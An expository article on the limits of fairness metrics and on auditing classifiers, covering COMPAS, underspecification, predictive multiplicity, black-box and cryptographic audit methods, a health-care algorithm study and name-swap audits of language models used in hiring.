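The records can keep doctors from ever discovering the mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for anyone with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If ECMO machines later improve, nobody will find out whether they could now save the excluded patients. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that the problem arises even when the prediction does not change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death still appears to confirm the prediction.

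*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This could work where doctors sometimes overrule the model. In the tumor example they never do, so the hospital would have no such patients to study. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomized trial in which only some caregivers see the predictions.

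The theorems do not cover real models that use many features, many of them continuous, or the usual situation in which doctors treat some patients and not others. The paper leaves these cases to future work. It offers the table as a way to judge past deployments that nobody had evaluated properly, not as a test for new ones.

### Equal calibration forces unequal error rates

The next conflict can arise even if nobody acts on a prediction. It became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the records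 of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right.

Suppose a court uses a classifier that scores people as high or low. In both group A and group B, 60 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers reoffend, so a score means the same thing in both groups. Each group has 1,000 people, but group A has more high scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
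| High scorers | 500 | 200 |
| Low scorers | 500 | 800 |
| People who reoffend | 300 + 100 = 400 | 120 + 160 = 280 |
| People who do not | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 80/720 = 11% |
| False negative rate | 100/400 = 25% | 160/280 = 57% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who get a low score. Although the classifier is perfectly calibrated in both groups, a non-reoffender in group A is three times as likely to get a high score as a non-reoffender in group B.

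Chouldechova ties these quantities together in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are related by FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where the base rate p is the share of the group that reoffends and PPV is the share of high scorers who reoffend. The FPR is 0.40/0.60 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.75 = 0.33 for group A and 0.28/0.72 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.43 = 0.11 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups, wherever the court sets its cutoff.

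In the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With these rates, the equation shows that even if COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups, equal PPV would have required a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores with any number of levels. They consider three requirements: scores are calibrated in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. In the example, reoffenders average 0.50 in group A and 0.37 in group B, and non-reoffenders average 0.33 in group A and 0.24 in group B.

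The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who reoffend. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everybody else. If these averages are the same in both groups, then

group A: 600x + 400y = 400

group B: 720x + 280y = 280

If the groups have different base rates, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the classifier must predict perfectly who will reoffend. If the base rates are the same, the two equations become one, and other solutions are possible. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. These results don't depend on how the scores were produced, so they apply equally to a panel of judges.

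Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but they do not guarantee it. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give everybody the same score, which a court could not use to distinguish one person from another.

The effect of the unequal error rates depends on how the court uses the scores. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives low scorers a short term and high scorers a long one. With terms of 6 and 12 months, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve an average of 1.3 months longer than their counterparts in group B. If high scorers instead received help finding work, the same false positives would lead to extra help rather than longer sentences.

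### The choice of label and of error measure

Cofone (2025) criticizes such trade-offs in a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, arguing that accuracy is always relative to the output variable someone chose to predict, which may contain the bias that a fairness rule is meant to correct.

This objection applies to reoffending, because risk tools usually predict a new arrest. Suppose 40 percent of each group commit another crime, but the police arrest every offender in group A and only 70 percent of those in group B. The recorded rates would be 40 and 28 percent, as in the example. If the label were crimes instead of arrests, the base rates would be equal and the theorem would no longer apply. But the court would also learn that its scores were miscalibrated, because they were too low for group B.

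People also care about different error measures. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the false positive rate, while a judge looking at a high score wants to know what share of high scorers reoffend. A court that gives up equal calibration can equalize false positive and false negative rates across groups, but the same score would then correspond to different reoffending rates in different groups.

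Cofone's argument is strong against its main target, the general claim that fairness must reduce accuracy. It does not remove the conflict between the fairness measures, which Cofone accepts cannot all hold at once. A better label may narrow or widen the gap in base rates, and any gap that remains will produce the same conflict.

This is the easiest result here to apply to a real system, since anyone with the outcome data can check whether base rates differ. An auditor who finds unequal error rates in a calibrated classifier has found a real difference in how it treats people. But that difference alone is not evidence of a flaw in the code, because any calibrated classifier would show some difference of this kind on the same data.

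### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Each example so far has involved a single model. But the same training procedure could usually have produced many others, and the accuracy test may not distinguish between them.

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which they set aside at random from the same source as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on such data. The developers may get one or another depending on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values. These models may behave differently on cases the test does not cover.

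A standard model of epidemics, for example, has two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early data are therefore enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately.

| | β | D | Early growth rate | Share infected at the peak |
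|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 per day | 30% |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 per day | 4.5% |

Both models fit the first weeks equally well. A city that used them to decide whether it needed emergency hospitals could get opposite answers. More data from the same weeks would not help, but doctors could rule out one of the models by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

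D'Amour and colleagues also study a simplified neural network whose first-layer weights are chosen at random. They prove that, as the network and the dataset grow, two networks with different random weights reach the same test error, but a small shift in the inputs, designed to exploit one of them, can triple its error and barely affect the other. The proof applies to networks that predict a number, and it assumes idealized data and a shift chosen to do damage. It shows that models with equal test scores can have very different weaknesses, but not that ordinary changes in the data would expose them.

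Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger classifier trained on more data was more accurate throughout, but its copies still varied much more on some damaged pictures than on ordinary ones.

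They found something similar in a model that looks for diabetic eye disease. AUC varied more among ten copies of the model on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 pictures, but the difference in AUC spread was larger than chance would easily explain.

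Any accurate model trained on the pneumonia records would tend to have the asthma problem, whereas underspecification causes a defect in only some copies of a model. Retraining can therefore help developers diagnose a failure. If every copy makes the same mistake, the data or the label is the likely cause. If only some do, the developers may be able to keep a better copy without losing accuracy.

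They need a stress test to find the better copy, one that measures behavior the ordinary test leaves out. They can compare results across groups of people, try data from a new source, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes, but someone has to think of the right test. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by defining the smallest stress test needed to decide between two candidate models.

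### Who gets a different answer

Classifiers can also disagree about the ordinary test cases. Suppose two yes/no classifiers each classify 900 of 1,000 loan applicants correctly. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about 200 applicants, and the decision for each of those applicants depends on which classifier the bank happened to install.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. The models being compared form the Rashomon set, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines as all models whose error on a test set is within a chosen margin of a reference model's error. The margin is a judgment call, and a wider one allows more disagreement among the models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports earlier findings that predictions vary most near the cutoff between yes and no, and that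 this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

A rejected loan applicant can reasonably complain if an equally accurate model would have approved her. The accuracy of the bank's model is no reason to prefer it to the other one. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring such disagreements between models for individuals under the European Union's AI law. The method is to train many models on resampled data with different seeds and settings, keep the accurate ones, and count how often they disagree.

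Multiplicity also makes it possible to search equally accurate models for one that discriminates less, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes. Such a search may reduce a gap between groups with little or no loss of accuracy. It cannot find a calibrated model that avoids the base-rate conflict, because the theorem applies to every model in the set.

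It is harder to establish how common these disagreements are. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, but they chose the applications, so their result doesn't show how common it is elsewhere. Researchers usually cannot list every model in a Rashomon set, so they train a sample. Any disagreement within the sample proves that the training procedure does not fully determine the model's predictions, but a sample of ten models that all agree may have missed others that would disagree. An outsider who can only query the deployed model cannot run this check, because it requires the training data and the means to retrain the model.

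## What can be proved from inputs and outputs alone

An outsider without the training data or code can still run a black-box test by sending a classifier inputs and recording its outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least enough access to run such tests. The evidence comes from the system itself, the owner does not have to reveal trade secrets, and the same test works on a ruleset and on a neural network. Auditors can also run these tests before anyone uses the classifier. Cen and Alur concede that the tests cannot show anything about the developers' intentions or working practices, and that some questions require access to the classifier's internals.

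A black-box test normally covers a small sample of the possible inputs, so its result is an estimate. Cen and Alur therefore treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a procedure for deciding between two claims with a known risk of error.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose an auditor wants to measure a lender's demographic parity gap. She draws 200 applicants at random from each of two groups and finds that the classifier approves 54 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other, a gap of 6 percentage points. Another random sample would have given a different figure. If the true approval rates are p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, and each sample contains n people, the standard error of the gap (its typical distance from the true value) is

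√( p<sub>A</sub>(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)/n + p<sub>B</sub>(1 − p<sub>B</sub>)/n )

With both rates near one half and n = 200, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the auditor knows the gap only to within about 10 points. Her data are compatible with anything from a gap of 16 points in favor of the first group to one of 4 points in favor of the second.

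Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people:

| People per group | Uncertainty of the gap, either way |
|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 points |
| 800 | 4.9 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points |
| 19,200 | 1.0 point |

Other claims concern failures that should almost never happen. If 3,000 random tests show no failures, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or just under 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, after n tests without a failure, an auditor can say with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests, all without a failure.

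The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Three thousand tests without an error on pictures from familiar cameras give no bound for a new camera, and the eye-disease models of D'Amour and colleagues differed in accuracy when the camera was new. A low average error rate can also hide a complete failure in a small group. Suppose one applicant in 5,000 is in the same position as Amira, the full-time carer who was refused because of the combined effect of four reasonable rules. A random sample of 3,000 applications then has a 55 percent chance of including nobody like her, so the office could refuse every such person and still pass.

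### Who has to prove what

An audit also needs a starting presumption. Suppose the law allows a gap of up to 5 points and accepts a 5 percent risk of a wrong finding. If the law presumes that the lender complies, the auditor has to prove a violation. With 200 people per group, that requires a measured gap above 13.2 points, which is the permitted 5 plus 1.645 standard errors. If the law presumes a violation, the lender has to prove compliance. The usual test would then require a measured gap below 5 − 8.2 points, which is negative, so no result from a sample this small could clear the lender. With 19,200 people per group, the two thresholds are 5.8 and 4.2 points, and most results lead to the same finding under either presumption.

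Cen and Alur point out that the presumption changes the owner's incentive to share data. A lender that must prove compliance has good reason to supply more data, but it gains nothing by doing so if the law presumes it compliant. They criticize New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, for requiring "statistically significant" bias audits without stating the presumption. A significant result can only refute the starting presumption, so if the city presumes compliance and the tool does comply, no amount of data will produce one.

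Repeated testing raises the risk of error. An auditor who checks a fully compliant classifier against 20 independent criteria, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of raising at least one. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data in successive audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees.

### Choosing queries adaptively

An auditor can sometimes use far fewer queries if she chooses each one based on the answers so far. Suppose she knows that a lender approves everyone above some income, and that there are 1,024 possible cutoffs. Each time she asks about an applicant in the middle of the remaining cutoffs, the answer rules out half of them, so she can find the right one in ten queries. She can then work out the gap from income records without more queries.

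The general method is to keep a list of all the models that fit the answers so far and ask only about inputs on which those models disagree. It relies on knowing what kind of model the lender uses. It also tends to reconstruct the model, which the owner may want to keep secret.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method that extracts less. Each query consists of one person from each group, and the owner reveals only the difference between their outputs. With two groups, the difference is 1 if only the first person gets the favorable output, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both get the same output. The average difference over random pairs is the demographic parity gap. The auditor uses the answers to train a bias probe, a model that predicts the difference for any pair. She can then see where the classifier treats the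 groups most differently, for example among people with several previous arrests.

The saving has a limit. Suppose a classifier might treat the groups alike on all 1,000 types of pair, or on all but one. An answer about one type eliminates only that type, so the auditor has to ask about nearly all of them, whatever order it uses. The star number of a class of models is the largest number of such isolated exceptions that the class allows. Ajarra and Basu prove that learning a probe that is wrong on at most a share ε of random pairs takes a number of queries at least proportional to the smaller of the star number and 1/ε. With 1,000 possible exceptions and a tolerated error of 1 percent, that is on the order of 100 queries. A second term in the bound grows with another measure of how flexible the class is.

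This limit applies to learning the probe, which many auditors do not need to do. Two probes can disagree about many pairs and still imply the same gap. An auditor who wants only the gap can always estimate it by random sampling, and the number of samples required does not depend on the kind of model.

For very flexible models, the auditor may have no better option than random sampling. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, cite a proof that no black-box strategy can outperform uniform random sampling when the model can be sufficiently complex. If a model can give any output to any input, its answer about one applicant carries no information about the next. On three small datasets, Ajarra and Basu found that their method generally had a much smaller error than random sampling after 1,000 queries, but the auditor in these tests only had to search a limited set of candidate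 models. For a large neural network that nobody can describe in advance, the sample sizes in the table above are probably close to the number of queries she would need.

### What explanations add

The owner could also give an explanation with each output. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries this saves when the auditor tests whether a classifier is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change the output. Without explanations, she can send random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1 percent of all such pairs produce different outputs, she needs to send about 300 pairs to have a 95 percent chance of finding one that does.

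For a linear classifier, one query is enough if the owner returns a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input that would have received the other output. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

2 × (monthly income in thousands of dollars) + 1 × (years at current address)

is at least 10. An applicant with an income of 3 and two years at her address scores 8, and the lender refuses her. The closest point at which it would approve her is an income of 3.8 and 2.4 years. The shortest way to the boundary of a linear classifier always changes the features in proportion to their weights, here 0.8 to 0.4, or two to one. A feature with a weight of zero, such as age in this example, does not change at all. The auditor can therefore read off every feature that matters from a single answer.

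Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor explanation describes a region around the input in which the classifier gives the same output. Yadav and colleagues prove that even truthful anchors can fail to reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, though in an experiment on income data, typical anchors cut that number by more than half.

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of yes/no questions that led to the output. If the feature appears on the path, the auditor has found it. Otherwise she changes one of the other features on the path to reach a new branch. In the worst case she has to explore the whole tree, but the average over 1,000 runs was far lower:

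| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings depend on the auditor knowing the model's type and on the explanations being honest. She can partly check a counterfactual by submitting it as a new query and by testing points closer to the original input. Checking anchors takes so many samples that Yadav and colleagues recommend plain random testing when the owner may be lying.

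Sensitivity to a feature is also different from a gap between groups. St George's admissions program had no field for race, so an auditor would have had to think of testing surnames and places of birth. A linear model with a tiny weight on age counts as sensitive to age even if that weight almost never changes a decision.

### When the owner changes the model afterwards

A thorough audit can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model in the meantime. Another paper by Ajarra and Basu, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), considers an owner who tells the auditor what kind of model will come next. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs with the current model's outputs, estimates the current gap, and searches the new class of models for ones with the same gap. Weak auditing requires finding one such model, and strong auditing requires finding all of them so that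 the owner can choose freely among them.

If the new class is a finite list, the sample size that suffices for weak auditing grows in proportion to

(1/ε²) × ln(8F/δ)

where ε is the tolerated error in the gap, F is the number of models on the list and δ is the accepted risk of failure. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the sample. A longer list costs much less. With δ at 5 percent, going from a thousand candidate models to a million raises the requirement by a little under 60 percent.

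For infinite classes of models, the sample size depends on how many different patterns of treatment between the groups the class can produce. If there is no limit to the patterns of outputs the models can fit, neither form of auditing is possible. This result does not apply to real neural networks, because they have finitely many weights, but auditing them may still require a very large sample.

Ajarra and Basu tried replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the error in the gap between groups was 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on data about student performance. In the text, they report an error consistently below 0.5 points, but their results table contradicts this. The decisions can change even if the gap doesn't, because the new model can approve the same share of each group but refuse different people.

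An undeclared update is a harder problem. Verma and colleagues calculate how far the gap could grow if the new model has to match the old one only on the people the auditor has checked. Their lower bound on the possible increase is

(N − B) / s<sub>max</sub>

Here N is the number of people for whom a different output would widen the gap, B is the number of people the auditor checked, and s<sub>max</sub> is the size of the larger group. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each group and approves 300 in group A and 250 in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. N is 450, the 200 refused in group A plus the 250 approved in group B. If the auditor checked 200 people, the gap could rise by at least (450 − 200)/500, or 50 points.

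This worst case assumes a model that can fit any pattern of outputs, and the increase stayed below the theoretical figure in experiments with logistic regression and neural networks. The worst case still shows that a certificate covers only one version of a classifier. Retesting a new version requires fairly little data in this example, because a new random sample of 200 people per group would easily reveal a gap of 60 points.

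### Checking whether the answers are honest

All of these methods measure the answers the auditor receives, which may differ from those applicants get. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed the scam advertisements Japanese regulators were searching for, but did not screen all of its advertisements in the same way.

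Their first result is a lower bound on how many answers an owner would have to alter to hide a gap:

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n<sub>min</sub>

In this formula, d is the true gap in the audit sample, ε is the largest gap the rules allow, and n<sub>min</sub> is the number of people in the smaller group. Group size matters because one altered answer in a group of 200 moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point. With 400 people in two equal groups and a gap one point over the limit, the bound is 0.01 × 200 = 2, so two altered answers are enough to bring the gap down to the limit. Unequal groups make the problem worse, since a single answer in a smaller group of 40 would move its rate by 2.5 points.

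An audit of 400 people has an uncertainty of 10 points, so it could not have established a one-point excess anyway. A violation large enough for such an audit to prove would take more alterations to conceal. Concealing an excess of 20 points, for example, would take at least 40 alterations.

An auditor can look for alterations by including some queries to which she already knows the classifier's answer. Godinot and colleagues give the probability that at least one of these checks exposes the owner:

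P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>

- n is the number of answers in the audit.
- m is the number that the owner has altered.
- k is the number of check queries.
- q is the probability that the owner cannot tell a check from an ordinary query. It is 1 if the checks are perfectly disguised and 0 if the owner recognizes all of them.

For one check, the owner has altered the answer with probability qm/n, so the check reveals nothing with probability 1 − qm/n. The probability that none of the k checks reveals anything is (1 − qm/n)^k.

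With q = 1, n = 400 and k = 20, the probability of detecting an owner who altered two answers is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 10 percent. With 40 altered answers, it is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent, but it falls to 64 percent if the owner recognizes half of the checks. Detecting two altered answers with 95 percent probability would take 598 checks by the same formula, more than the 400 queries in the audit.

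Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from the owner's public interface or from crowd workers. The public interface seems the better source, because a mismatch with a crowd worker's label may reflect an ordinary classifier error rather than manipulation. Verma and colleagues also cite research in which an auditor's prior knowledge helped against manipulation only while the owner did not know what the auditor knew.

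Another defense, which Ajarra and Basu add to their bias probes, is to replace each query with several from a neighborhood of similar inputs and take the most common answer. This works if each answer has a probability β below one half of being misleading, whether because the owner altered it or because the neighbors really differ. The number of repetitions needed grows with 1/(1 − 2β)², so raising β from 10 to 40 percent multiplies it by 16. In a simulation with the COMPAS data and a 40 percent chance of attack, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points. But the method fails if the owner alters most of the answers.

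### Hiding which answers the auditor will check

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the owner never learns which answers count. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in somebody else's database without revealing which entry. An audit might run as follows:

1. The auditor and the owner agree on a long list of candidates, say 2,000 applicants, that represents the people the classifier deals with.
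2. The owner runs the classifier on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table.
3. The owner sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from the table. The digest does not reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to them.
4. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the applicants at random. Some check queries with known answers are among them.
5. For each one, she sends an encrypted request. The owner's computer combines the request with the entire table and returns an encrypted result. Only the auditor can decrypt it, and the owner cannot tell which entry she read.
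6. She verifies the results against the digest, compares the checks with the answers she already knew, and calculates the gap.

The cryptography prevents the owner from adjusting the answers to suit the sample. It also prevents the auditor from learning anything beyond the 400 answers she would have received in an ordinary audit.

The effect on manipulation is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The main theorem gives a number of altered answers that is enough for the owner to pass with a chosen probability. For a one-point excess, two equal groups and a 95 percent chance of passing, that number is 220 of the 2,000 answers, or 11 percent, compared with half a percent in the ordinary audit. But the theorem does not prove that the owner needs that many. The proven minimum for lowering the gap on the whole list by one point is 10 answers in 2,000, the same half a percent. The protocol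 makes it hard for the owner to be sure of passing, but an owner willing to risk failing might alter far fewer answers.

Godinot and colleagues also calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming an owner who wants to hide half of the gap. With 50 check queries, three of the results were:

| Data and groups | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|
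| COMPAS, race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The detection rates roughly double, but largely because of how the researchers set up the comparison. In all seven cases, they assume about enough alterations to remove the whole gap from the list under the new protocol, but only half of it in the ordinary audit. The rates were also calculated from the detection formula, not measured by trying to catch an actual manipulator. Detection is poor under both methods for the hate speech data because the gap is under one point and the smaller group makes up only 8 percent of the list.

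The protocol takes little time and data transfer. A lookup in a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes/no answers, took about 1 millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic. With a table of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 mebibytes. These measurements exclude preparing the digest and running the classifier on the whole list, which in the example is five times as long as the audit sample.

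Only the check queries test whether the owner filled the table with the classifier it actually uses; hiding the sample does not guarantee this. The result also depends on the list, since a classifier can be fair to the 2,000 people on it and unfair to everybody else. Godinot and colleagues note that an auditor could avoid a shared list if the owner ran the model on encrypted inputs, but this takes far more computation and often requires changing the model.

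### What a zero-knowledge proof certifies

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In an audit, the owner publishes a digest of the model's weights, which commits the owner to that model without disclosing it. The owner then runs the model on agreed inputs and proves that the outputs, or a gap calculated from them, came from the model behind the digest. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. Faking a valid proof for altered answers is practically impossible, so within its scope the proof is much stronger evidence than a few check queries.

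Godinot and colleagues list one such proof certifying that an owner trained a decision tree fairly, and another certifying that a model is fair on the data it receives during deployment. They object that these methods need the owner's active cooperation and may require a lot of computation. Secure hardware can serve a similar purpose, but the auditor then has to trust its manufacturer.

The proof covers only the model behind the digest and the data used in the calculation. A lender could certify one model and decide applications with another, unless every decision came with its own proof tied to the same digest. If the agreed inputs do not resemble the real applicants, the certified gap will be exact for those inputs but may be wrong for the applicants. The proof also does not test whether the criterion is right. Amira's benefit office could prove that it refused her by applying its four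 rules correctly, without showing that the rules themselves were sound.

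## Audits and trials of classifiers in use

To judge whether a classifier serves its purpose, an auditor needs evidence about what happens to the patients, job applicants or benefit claimants it sorts. She can compare past scores with later records, submit pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute, examine the inner workings of a copy of the model, or run the classifier alongside the existing decision process.

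### Comparing scores with later records

This design requires a classifier's past scores and later records of the same people. The auditor groups people by score and checks whether those with equal scores had similar outcomes. Her verdict can depend entirely on which records she uses.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial classifier that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

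The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, with about 100,000 yearly scores between them. The researchers linked each score to insurance claims, which record costs, and to health records, which contain diagnoses and laboratory results. They then compared Black and White patients who had the same score:

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
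| Yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The classifier did not use race as an input, but at equal scores Black patients were sicker than white patients, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. An audit that looked only at costs would have missed this, because the scores were well calibrated to costs for both groups.

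Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the gap because they knew the label was total medical cost, used as a proxy for need. The classifier predicted cost accurately. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients', probably because Black patients had more trouble getting care or trusted their doctors less.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs and differed only in what they predicted. One predicted avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

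| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3 percent | Black patients in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, but that comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a classifier makes its predictions, so a hospital should not expect a new label to achieve as much.

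The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The doctors who made the final choice of patients did little to correct the bias in the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. According to the paper, the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but its significance test gives a p-value of 0.83 for that difference.

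The study measured how sick patients were. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the program, but the records could not confirm this because they do not show how the same patients would have done without the extra care. Records can also mislead when earlier decisions affected the outcome, as with self-fulfilling predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this and ruled out a large effect of the program on the study's health measures.

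### Pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute

An auditor without outcome records can still test a classifier by submitting pairs of inputs that differ in a single attribute and comparing the outputs. The method comes from labor economics. In the early 2000s, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to American employers, and résumés with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

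Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same test to fourteen language models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026:

1. They drew about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each one they wrote four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.
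3. They showed each model one candidate at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview.
4. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

Each model judged 24,024 pairs. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White candidate got a yes, c the number in which only the Black candidate did, and n the number of pairs, then

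gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, this is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names. That is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters had found among human recruiters at 108 large companies. If the name made no difference, b and c should be about equal. The paper tests this with

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time by chance. Here it is about 186.

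Nine of the thirteen later models favored Black names by a statistically significant margin, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. The other four had no clear gap. A second set of pairs tested gender. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, with positive numbers where a model favored White or male candidates and negative numbers where it favored Black or female ones.

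| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in the training that shapes a finished model's behavior caused it. The evidence for a general shift is thin because only one of the models is from 2023, and they did not test their explanation. They tested general-purpose models with one fixed instruction. An employer's screening product may add its own criteria and cutoffs, so its gap could differ even if it runs on one of these models.

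How the auditor asks the question matters too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, applicants with Black names got a yes 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. This figure is an average over five models, so gaps in opposite directions could have canceled out.

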